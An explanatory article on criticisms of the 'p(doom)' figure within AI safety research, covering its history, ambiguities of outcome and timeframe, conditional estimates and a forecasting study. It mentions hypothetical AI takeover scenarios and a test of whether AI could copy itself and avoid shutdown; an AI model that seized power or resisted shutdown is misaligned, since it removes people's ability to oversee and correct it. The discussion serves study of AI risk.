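# Objections to p(doom) from within AI safety research

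## What p(doom) is and who inside AI safety objects to it

P(doom) is the probability a person gives that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will end in catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. People usually don't state what they count as doom. Some mean the death of every human, while others mean a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such outcomes, used the figure as shorthand before journalists and podcast hosts began asking scientists and company heads for theirs in 2023. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has put his below 0.01%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10 to 25%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.9% or more. Some people in AI safety dislike the figure, including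 some who think catastrophe is very likely.

Liron Shapira regularly asks guests on his podcast, *Doom Debates*, for their p(doom). In the November 2025 episode *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he asked Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and which now works on the dangers of very capable AI. Harms replied that he "kind of" hated p(doom) as a meme. He said humanity was on track for doom if it kept to anything like its current path, but that a probability was the wrong tool for describing a situation in which people have power over the result. Shapira then asked him to assume that AI companies continue without regulation, at whatever pace makes the most money. Harms objected again, then put the probability above 80% and probably below 95% if development continues as it is going, adding that the number did not convey much.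 The other guest, former MIRI researcher Jeremy Gillen, shared Harms's reservations and said he had not thought about it much, but guessed between 90% and 99% on the same condition.

Shapira compared asking guests for their p(doom) to asking how likely it is that the Earth is round. He wants to know whether a guest is "in the same zone" as he is, and he would take an answer below 1% as a no. He has since said that he learns about one bit from the answer, the information in a single yes or no. He thinks that bit is important because more than a third of his guests either name a figure outside the range from 10% to 90% or get stuck on what such a probability could mean. The question met that modest standard with Harms and Gillen, who both turned out to expect catastrophe if nothing changes. The figures were much less useful for comparing the three men, because Shapira's 50% took into account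 futures in which humanity pauses and his guests' figures did not.

### Credence, calibration and the two kinds of view

A p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 70% should be willing to bet up to £7 on it to win £3. A credence doesn't require a record of past cases, so a person can hold one about an event that has never happened.

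Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, so a single p(doom) estimate cannot show whether the person who gave it is well calibrated.

A person can also hold two estimates of the same thing. The inside view comes from her own model of the problem, before she adjusts for what others think. The all-things-considered view also takes into account her own fallibility and other people's opinions. In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10 to 20% as his all-things-considered view. Either number could accurately be quoted as his p(doom).

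Harms drew on this distinction when Shapira pressed him. (He says "outside view" where this account says "all-things-considered view".) Someone who wants to average many people's guesses should collect inside views, he argued, and someone who wants to predict how he will behave should ask for the other number. Anyone who wants to learn how the world works needs a third quantity, the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is a multiplication when one writes it in odds:

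new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one person starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and another at 50% (1 to 1), and both see the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The first moves to 25% (1 to 3) and the second to 75% (3 to 1). A reader couldn't tell from the final figures alone that both had updated on the same evidence.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment by Tim Tyler, a programmer, on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom worried about AI long before it was common to do so. Tyler asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested that doom sells. He was not writing only about AI, and also mentioned the Doomsday Clock and Al Gore. In 2010 he used the term again on LessWrong to argue that organisations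 that raise money to avert catastrophe are poor sources for p(doom) because they have an interest in a high figure. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay on the trouble with p(doom), traces the term to an inside joke among rationalists in the late 2000s. Tyler's 2009 comment fits that date, but it fits the description of an inside joke less well because he was criticising the insiders.

The term next appears about eleven years later. On 6 November 2021 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, was discussing disaster scenarios with Yudkowsky in a written chat, which MIRI published the following March as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). In one scenario, an AI system starts visibly manipulating people. Shah could see how this led to catastrophe if the programmers ignored the warning sign, and called the point "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that it might shift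 his estimate, though it did not feel like the main issue. He did not explain the term and Yudkowsky did not ask about it, which is weak evidence that researchers were already using it in private. Nobody seems to have documented a link between Tyler's use and Shah's, and there may not be one, since anyone who thinks in probabilities and worries about doom could easily coin the term.

Yudkowsky's role is disputed. On 1 April 2022 he published a bleak LessWrong post, known as "Death with Dignity", in the form of an April Fools' piece. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making AI safe, but that people should still aim to improve its log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, the log odds rise by one bit whenever the odds double, whether the probability goes from 0.1%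 to 0.2% or from 50% to 67%. By this measure, work can be worthwhile even if it leaves the probability of survival at roughly 0%.

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a later LessWrong post, reproduces an exchange about whether Yudkowsky's post had started the habit of trading numbers. A commenter called Orthonormal told Yudkowsky that p(doom) was a predictable outgrowth of the discussion his post had kicked off. Yudkowsky answered that he had written about changes in log odds and had never tried to give an absolute number. That is literally true, but he had also rounded humanity's chances to 0%, which a reader could reasonably take as a number. Orthonormal's guess is a plausible account of how the habit spread, but it cannot explain where the term came from, because Shah had used it almost five months earlier. The writer who reproduced the exchange had long assumed that Yudkowsky more or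 less coined the concept, and was surprised to find him complaining about it.

The term p(doom) came into general use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Harms remembers it turning up everywhere after that. Others say it became prominent in 2023, when OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and well-known scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI. By the end of that year, newspapers were explaining p(doom) to their readers.

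### The main texts of the internal critique

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (1 January 2024) made the first sustained case against the term on LessWrong. He labels the post complete speculation, somewhat informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. He writes for people who want to reduce existential risk, the risk of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential, and he worries that the term is hurting their cause. He objects partly to its ambiguity, but much of the post is about persuasion. He argues that most people find explicit probabilities odd, and also find it odd that AI might kill everyone, so presenting the two together invites them to reject both. He would rather people got used to probabilities on harmless subjects first, for instance by giving a 60% chance that they will go to a party. With listeners who understand probability, he recommends specifying which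 future events are being discussed. With everyone else, he would use ordinary words such as "It's risky."

Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) in a short thread on X, probably from 2025 or a little earlier, which *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reprints in full. He recalls spending two decades telling people to stop trading "AI timelines", their guesses about when AI will match humans, at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, they invented p(doom) to trade instead. He then lists five complaints. First, a useful estimate would give the probability of doom under some course of action. Second, people with the same number may have wildly different models of the problem. Third, the numbers are rough log odds, and forcing intuitions into that form may distort them. Fourth, most people lack the elementary training in calibration and prediction markets needed to state such a number meaningfully.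 Fifth, people use the number socially as a sort of astrological sign. He suggests asking people instead for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

The longest of the three texts appeared on LessWrong in 2026, and its writer calls p(doom) a dumb meme. He is almost certainly Harms, because he mentions giving a short version of the same rant on Shapira's podcast in late 2025, and the arguments match. He objects that the figure is vague, that it blurs together inside views, all-things-considered views and likelihood ratios, and that it encourages fatalism. He doesn't object to numbers in general, and he likes prediction markets, where people bet on events under written rules about who wins. He also doesn't mind vague talk if everyone can tell it is vague. Someone who hears "I'm worried about AI risk" knows there is more to ask, whereas "40%" sounds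 like a finished answer. He advises people to withhold simple numbers until they have agreed on what the number measures. He says the best reply he has had came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that the meme is at least catchy enough to make people think about a danger they would otherwise ignore. Harms agrees that it does this, but thinks better questions could do it too.

Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it, according to his own account in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He had little confidence in any answer he could give. He also thought that the custom of demanding a figure on the spot makes such figures look more important than they are, an objection that would still apply to a more careful estimate.

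Several of these objections overlap, and no critic makes all of them:

| Objection | Who raises it |
|---|---|
| "Doom" names no particular outcome and no date. | King, Harms |
| The figure hides what it assumes people will do. | Yudkowsky, Harms |
| Equal figures can rest on very different models of the problem. | Yudkowsky |
| Turning an intuition into a number can distort it. | Yudkowsky |
| Few people have the training to state such a number well. | Yudkowsky |
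| One figure mixes evidence, prior belief and deference to others. | Harms |
| The number has become a badge of group membership. | King, Yudkowsky |
| Explicit probabilities put the general public off. | King |
| Asking for quick numbers makes them seem to matter more than they do. | Nanda |

### What the critics think of the danger

Most of these critics still take the risk seriously. Yudkowsky told Shah in their 2021 conversation, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, that he expected "the world to die", and he has since co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Public lists of p(doom) figures put him above 95%, even though he objects to p(doom). Harms would tell the companies racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to stop. He also says he is "not a doomer", because he does not think it good to count humanity out. King gives no estimate in his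 post, but he argues against the term entirely on the grounds that it does nothing to reduce the risk from AI.

Some optimists are also uneasy about the number. Shah told Yudkowsky that he was the more optimistic of the two. In an interview about his reasons for optimism, he once gave an optimistic figure of 90%, considering only the danger of AI systems working against humans. In a comment on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he asked readers not to take the figure too seriously. He said he might have given 80% or 95% at another time of day or with slightly different wording, but doubted he would have said 70% or 99%.

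Others in the field think the complaint goes too far. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* defended asking for the probability of an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world. He thought it would be "crazy" to discuss that risk and never give an overall estimate, and he found the objection especially strange coming from Yudkowsky, who has such strong opinions on the subject. In practice, though, he finds it most valuable to estimate the chance of a bad outcome conditional on how hard the technical problem turns out to be and what people do about it.

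## Naming the outcome and the time span

Questions about p(doom) usually don't specify what counts as doom or by when it has to happen. King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists four things people may mean: that AI kills us within five or ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever a person can, or that we die soon after the arrival of superintelligence. King says there are about ten more.

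These probabilities could be very different, and they depend on different questions. Someone who thinks that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will never become AGI has a reason to give a low probability of doom in the next ten years. That belief doesn't justify a low probability of doom once superintelligence arrives, which depends mainly on how hard it is to give such a system goals that match what people want. In a footnote, King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the probability that AI ever kills us, and that many people also use the term for other dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change.

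### Extinction, takeover, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of every human. An AI takeover, with AI systems that do not share human values in charge of the world, need not kill anyone. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. An existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, can happen with or without extinction. Some invented cases show how the four overlap:

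| What happens | Extinction | AI takeover | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems seize power and let humans live on without a say | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People fight a war with AI-designed weapons and nobody survives | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A few people use AI to set up a dictatorship that never ends | No | No | For nearly everyone | Yes |
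| A virus designed with AI kills half of humanity, and civilisation recovers | No | No | No | No |

People use "doom" even for cases like the last one. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values*. The list's examples of doom include an AI-created biological weapon that kills a large part of the population.

The wide sense of "existential" comes from two philosophers. In 2002 Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat that, if it came about, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord shortened this in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Later writers on AI adopted Ord's wording, including Joe Carlsmith in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential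 Risk?* (2021), a report on whether AI systems might seek power over people.

Both definitions include some futures that sound pleasant. Suppose AI systems left humans the solar system, where they lived in peace for billions of years, but took the rest of the reachable universe. Some people in AI safety would call that a good outcome, but it is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition because humanity would have lost almost everything it could have had. Someone who expected this future could honestly report a p(doom) of 10% and an existential risk above 90%.

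Newcomers are unlikely to guess the technical meaning of "existential" from the word itself. One commenter on King's post said that, going by plain English, he would have counted a social collapse as existential but probably not a future in which humanity never spreads beyond the solar system. He thought the technical meaning confused more people than it helped in public debate, and that it was usually better to name the concrete outcome, such as human extinction or AI takeover.

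### Christiano's four possible answers

Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and now heads the Alignment Research Center. In 2023, he published a set of estimates after people misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. Most of the estimates refer to "powerful AI", by which he meant AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a LessWrong post, repeats the estimates and includes two attempts to chart how they fit together.

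| Outcome | Estimate | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% that humans build AI systems that take over, plus 7% that those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover follows later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of an AI takeover, plus 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover, plus 9% from mass death without a takeover, plus 15% from other causes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

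Christiano could therefore have answered a question about his p(doom) with 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what he took the question to mean. Public lists of p(doom) figures give him 50%. The table has no figure for extinction in the strict sense. By "most humans" he meant more than half. He called the 9% an extinction probability when he added up the 46%, but when a reader asked about the wording, he said he had been imprecise.

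The 20% and the 22% overlap, so nobody should add them. Both include the 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people. Sorting the same numbers into outcomes that cannot happen together gives:

- 11% for a takeover in which most humans die within ten years of powerful AI
- 11% for a takeover in which most humans are still alive at that point
- 9% for mass death without a takeover
- 15% for a future that goes irreversibly wrong in some other way
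- 54% for none of these

More than half of his 46%, then, consisted of futures in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

Christiano's figures imply at least a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. Dividing 11% by 22% gives exactly 50%, but the 11% is part of the 20%, so it only includes deaths within ten years of powerful AI. A takeover could also kill most people later than that. If Christiano gave this a 3% chance, a number one of his readers made up, the probability of mass death given a takeover would be (11 + 3)/22, or about 64%. He did say that nearly all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, but a takeover in that period could still kill most people after it ended.

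He also distinguished between deaths caused by AI and deaths that happen soon after AI arrives. He thought there was a good chance that AI would speed up change so much that something else would kill people shortly afterwards. He would not describe those deaths as "from AI", though he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting. A p(doom) estimate may or may not include such deaths.

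### Newer figures

Those were his views in 2023. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) he put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He called both all-things-considered estimates.

In November, he gave two more figures for the coming year. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment would stop members of the audience from going about their lives normally, because they might be dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). About a week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI takeover in the next year was looking "more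 like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Christiano's figures went from 4% to 20% and back down to 10% in ten weeks, partly because they describe different outcomes. The 20% covers more ways for things to go wrong, since collateral damage can ruin a person's life without any takeover. The remark to Patel was also looser than the headline. Halfway between 1% and 10% in log odds is about 3%, so even September's 4% is "more like" 10% than 1%. But Christiano may also have become more worried. He said his view had changed partly because of the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

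Other researchers have also given recent figures with an outcome and a date. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35 to 40% in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). The following month Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). These figures do not show which of them is more pessimistic. They could agree about extinction, since a takeover need not kill everyone and Greenblatt's forecast runs several years longer.

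### Alice and Bob

A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* invented a conversation to show what happens when people overlook such differences. Alice thinks AI will very probably disempower humanity, but she isn't especially worried that it will kill everyone. She says her p(doom) is 90%. Bob is surprised and asks why AI systems would kill everyone. When she asks for his figure, he says it's about 5% and building AI is worth the risk.

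Bob was using "doom" to mean extinction. He thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but he accepts it as a necessary tradeoff. Alice leaves believing that he thinks disempowerment is 5% likely. They reported 90% and 5% even though they expect nearly the same things to happen.

Alice and Bob do disagree about whether advanced AI is worth losing control of the future. This is an important disagreement about values, but neither of them has noticed it. If Alice now tries to change Bob's mind, she will probably give him evidence that AI systems could take control, which he already believes. She could avoid this by first asking him what he meant.

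The cause of doom can be just as unclear as the outcome. Another commenter on King's post asked whether a p(doom) should include catastrophes unrelated to AI. His made-up numbers included a 5% chance that AI causes an avoidable doom, a 15% chance that AI prevents one, and a 50% chance that humans cause doom with or without AI. He asked what single number these should add up to. King agreed that this was another source of confusion, because one person could report a high p(doom) out of fear of bioterrorism and a listener could assume that she feared AI.

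### Different priors and different remedies

Nathan Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* argues for dropping the combined figure altogether. (Among rationalists, to "taboo" a word is to stop using it and say what one means instead.) Barnard compares a future in which everyone dies with one in which everyone who is born has a very good life, but humanity fails to capture 99.99% of the value the future could have held. P(doom) can cover both, and he thinks treating them alike is actively unhelpful.

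How bad the second future is depends on a disputed question in ethics. Total utilitarians judge a future by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it, so for them a small happy civilisation is a huge loss compared with one that fills the galaxies. Other people think that failing to create a happy person is much less serious than killing one. Barnard says that people with this view could reasonably care more about preventing a permanent totalitarian regime, or suffering on a vast scale, than about maximising the number of happy lives. They might not call the small happy civilisation doom.

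He also argues that each outcome needs its own prior, the probability a person assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. He doesn't say what the priors should be, but the debate over AI risk includes analogies that could inform them. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, which suggests a worrying prior for extinction. Empires often ruled weaker groups without wiping them out, which mainly suggests a worrying prior for takeover. Both analogies are weak, partly because people get to design the AI systems. But someone who found the history of empires convincing would have little reason to raise her estimate of extinction as much as her estimate of takeover, and she couldn't make that distinction with a single prior on "doom".

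Barnard's practical point concerns remedies. Two people can share a p(doom) when one of them fears that AI will take humans apart for their atoms and the other fears a slow loss of power in which nobody dies. Preventing these outcomes plausibly takes different work. Christiano's 2023 figures allow a rough check. If someone had found a way to rule out AI takeover and nothing else had changed, his 46% would have fallen to 24%. The remaining 24 points came from causes such as war, terrorism and permanent dystopia, and a perfectly obedient AI system could make some of those worse by serving the wrong people. (The true remainder would be somewhat higher, since some of the futures saved from takeover would go wrong in other ways.)

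One commenter on Barnard's post proposed four outcomes, based on whether humans go extinct and whether the future contains much value or little. Another cared most about what replaces humanity. He thought it would be a cosmic tragedy if everyone died and left only machines with no moral value, but that it might be "not so bad" if conscious machines took our place and built a rich culture across the universe, since every human dies eventually anyway. Barnard agreed that the distinction was important, provided the machines had good lives. A p(doom) that counts all human extinction as doom does not separate the two cases.

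One commenter blamed Bostrom for the confusion, saying that Bostrom's definition put extinction in the same category as losing most of the universe. He thought this made little practical difference as long as people in the field believed that losing most of the universe would almost certainly lead to extinction. He now finds it plausible that AI systems could take most of the universe without exterminating humanity, so he thinks the outcomes in between are worth naming.

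Some people still think intermediate outcomes are unlikely. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the danger, write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". For anyone who believes this, takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe have almost the same probability, so it makes little difference which one p(doom) refers to. The ambiguity matters most for people who expect a wider mix of outcomes, such as Christiano.

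### What a date changes

Suppose the risk of doom is the same every year and equals r. The probability that it happens at some point in the next n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 9.6% over 10 years, about 52% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, and more than 99.99% over 1,000 years. Three people who agree on the yearly risk could therefore give p(doom) figures of 10%, 52% and nearly 100%, because one is thinking about the next decade, another about this century and the third about the next thousand years.

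Hardly anyone thinks the risk is constant, and an estimate for a second date can show how a person expects it to change. A steady risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years. In September, Christiano put the three-year risk at 15%, which works out at almost 6% in each of the second and third years. He evidently expected the danger to grow, which the one-year figure alone would not have shown.

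Some estimates cover a period that starts from an event instead of ending on a calendar date. Most of Christiano's 2023 figures covered the ten years after powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, the deaths would count towards his 20% but not towards an estimate of extinction by 2050. To convert one kind of estimate into the other, a reader needs to know when the forecaster expects powerful AI.

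Even then, the conversion can go wrong. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano saw a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Dividing the 10% risk of takeover by that third gives a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives, provided both figures describe the same future. They may not, because the one in three assumes that nobody slows down, and Christiano gave a higher takeover risk, "significantly more than" 10%, for a race without precautions.

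On *Doom Debates*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12%, with no end date, and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. If all of that extinction counts as doom, it makes up at least three quarters of his p(doom). That leaves at most 3 percentage points for every other kind of doom, including later extinction and futures in which people survive without control.

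A reader of Christiano's estimates thought this was much too confident. His own figures were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, so only a sixth of his doom was early extinction. Anyone who compared the two men's p(doom) figures would conclude that he was five times as worried as Buterin. On extinction by 2050 they hardly differed. Nearly all of the gap came from other outcomes, which took up 50 percentage points of his estimate and at most 3 of Buterin's. (If Buterin uses "doom" to mean only extinction, then his two numbers say something about when he expects it and nothing about disempowerment.)

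### An attempt to settle the disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to test whether people who disagree about AI risk would come closer after weeks of serious discussion. The institute called it an adversarial collaboration, meaning a joint study by people on opposite sides of a question. The sceptical group had 11 members: nine superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range forecasts, and two experts on AI or related subjects. The concerned group consisted of 11 such experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in the wider effective altruism movement.

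The institute did name an outcome and a date when it asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the human population stayed below one million.

Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments.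 Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart.

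They were much closer on some other questions:

| Question | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI has at least one of several severe effects in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
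| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The severe effects in the third row were extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. Over a thousand years, the concerned group's forecast for these effects was only a third higher than the sceptics', whereas its forecast for catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times higher. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the thousand years. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, so much of their disagreement was about what would happen next and how fast. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly,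 while the concerned group was more inclined to ask what had happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived.

The date does not explain all of the convergence, because the thousand-year question also counted milder outcomes. The institute did not report the sceptics' forecasts for milder outcomes by 2100, or for extinction and collapse alone over a thousand years. The second row of the table suggests that the outcome alone made some difference. When the institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity, still before 2100, the concerned group's figure was 32 times the sceptics'.

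In the comments on the institute's summary, readers disagreed about what to conclude from the superforecasters not being persuaded. One superforecaster, who had worked on an earlier tournament but not on this project, argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade careful people with good track records, it is probably not very strong. A participant replied that the institute had chosen these superforecasters because they gave AI catastrophe a low probability, so their resistance was weaker evidence than a random group's would have been. The superforecaster conceded that he had slightly overstated his point. With only 11 people in each group, the medians should not carry much weight as estimates of the risk either, but they are better evidence of how much one person's answer depends on the question.

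A commenter called Ryan objected that the definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. In one of his scenarios, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people as they take over, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources. That would still be enough to support an enormous human population, and the economy would grow rapidly under AI control. Humanity would have lost its future, but neither the population nor the economy would have fallen far enough to meet the definition.

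The institute replied that it had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but had struggled to write satisfying rules for deciding whether a permanent dystopia had occurred or humanity had lost its long-term potential. Its concerned advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. Its question about AI displacing humans had a similar problem, because a future in which people willingly follow AI advisers who serve them well would count. A person may give a low probability without being optimistic if a precise question leaves out most of what she fears.

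### Whether a vague number still helps

Someone can accept all of this and still prefer a rough number to none. Christiano described his September figures as a way of "communicating roughly how big I think the problem is", and for that purpose it may not matter exactly where loss of control ends and takeover begins. A commenter on King's post complained that such estimates are good only to within a factor of ten, so that any p(doom) covers practically everything from 0% to 100%. Another answered that a factor of ten around 10% runs from about 1% to 50%, which is correct if the factor is applied to the odds. Someone who says 10% has at least ruled out both one in a million and near-certainty.

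Comparing p(doom) figures works only if speaker and listener have the same outcome and date in mind. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration went from 0.12% to 30%, a factor of 250, when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of outcomes. A friend who heard 0.12% from one sceptic and 30% from another would have thought they disagreed profoundly. Even Shapira's modest test of whether a guest is in the same zone as he is could have put the same sceptic on either side of his 1% line, depending on which question the sceptic answered.

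Harms doesn't mind vagueness that everyone can see, and the clearest damage comes from ambiguity that nobody notices. Alice would have been better off if Bob had said he was "not too worried", because she would probably have asked what he meant. A warning can also help. PauseAI tells readers of its list that people define p(doom) differently and often give no time horizon, which "makes comparing a bit difficult". But it still puts all the values in one list, so readers in a hurry will compare them anyway.

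Hubinger's remark was also grouped with less specific ones, even though he had named extinction and a period of ten years. After it caused a public row in September 2026, Axios wrote that influential people had held his position for years. As evidence it cited Hinton's 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, which had no date, and Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which had no date or definite outcome. Amodei could give that answer and still think extinction within a decade very unlikely.

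Christiano's lecture in Toronto was reported less accurately. He had said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". Wilkins began his article by saying that a coin toss might be the best odds of averting a "world-ending" takeover "over the next year or so". In the remarks Wilkins quoted, Christiano gave those odds for the fastest possible development and didn't give a date. His figure for the coming year was 20%, which included outcomes in which people survive.

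## Stating what the estimate assumes people will do

Christiano's 20% was lower than his coin flip partly because only the 20% allowed for whatever caution he expected people to show. Yudkowsky had this kind of difference in mind when he asked for "action-conditional doom" in his thread on X.

A conditional estimate is the probability of an outcome given that some stated thing happens or is done. Mathematicians write it with a vertical bar, which they read as "given". Someone who asks for a p(doom) could want any of these:

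- P(doom), the chance of doom after allowing for everything the speaker expects governments, companies and researchers to do
- P(doom | no further effort), the chance if nobody does more to prevent it than they do already
- P(doom | policy), the chance if people carry out some stated policy, such as a treaty to pause AI development

The unconditional number is an average over the things people might do, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks each one is. If humanity can only race or slow down, then

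P(doom) = P(race) × P(doom | race) + P(slow) × P(doom | slow)

Two invented people, Carol and David, both get 20% from this formula:

| | Carol | David |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity slows down | 80% | 20% |
| Doom if humanity races | 80% | 24% |
| Doom if humanity slows down | 5% | 4% |
| P(doom) | 20% | 20% |

Carol and David both put p(doom) at 20%, but Carol thinks a race would be more than three times as dangerous as David does. Her estimate is no higher than his because she trusts people to avoid a race. If talks about a slowdown collapsed and a race became certain, her p(doom) would rise to 80% and his to 24%, a difference nobody could have predicted from the 20% alone.

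Harms has met people like Carol, who tell him that their p(doom) is low because charging ahead would obviously be extremely dangerous and humanity isn't that stupid. He points out that a listener will take the low number to mean that the technology is fairly safe, which is close to the opposite of what they believe. This misreading could also do harm, because a minister who heard 20% from Carol and decided that no slowdown was needed would remove the reason her estimate was that low.

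Researchers' estimates also mix claims about the technology with claims about what people will do. *Why AI risk might be solved*, an issue of a newsletter on alignment research, summarises Christiano's earlier reasons for optimism as "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There may be no problem at all, people may be able to cope with it with a little effort, or they may coordinate and not build AI systems that destroy value. Any one of these is enough to avoid doom. But the first is about the technology and the last is about politics, and a reader can't tell from the total how much depends on each.

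### The charge of fatalism

The physicist Michael Nielsen believes that superintelligence poses an existential risk that people should take very seriously. But in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he calls the concept of a probability of doom "badly misleading". He writes that humanity's choices could make doom either almost inevitable within decades or extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with the term after repeatedly hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, ignoring that their own choices could change the outcome. He calls it a conceptual hazard, meaning that merely using the concept may lead a person into mistakes. He sees it as useful mainly for marketing, since a very high or very low figure from a respected person may make others stop and ask why.

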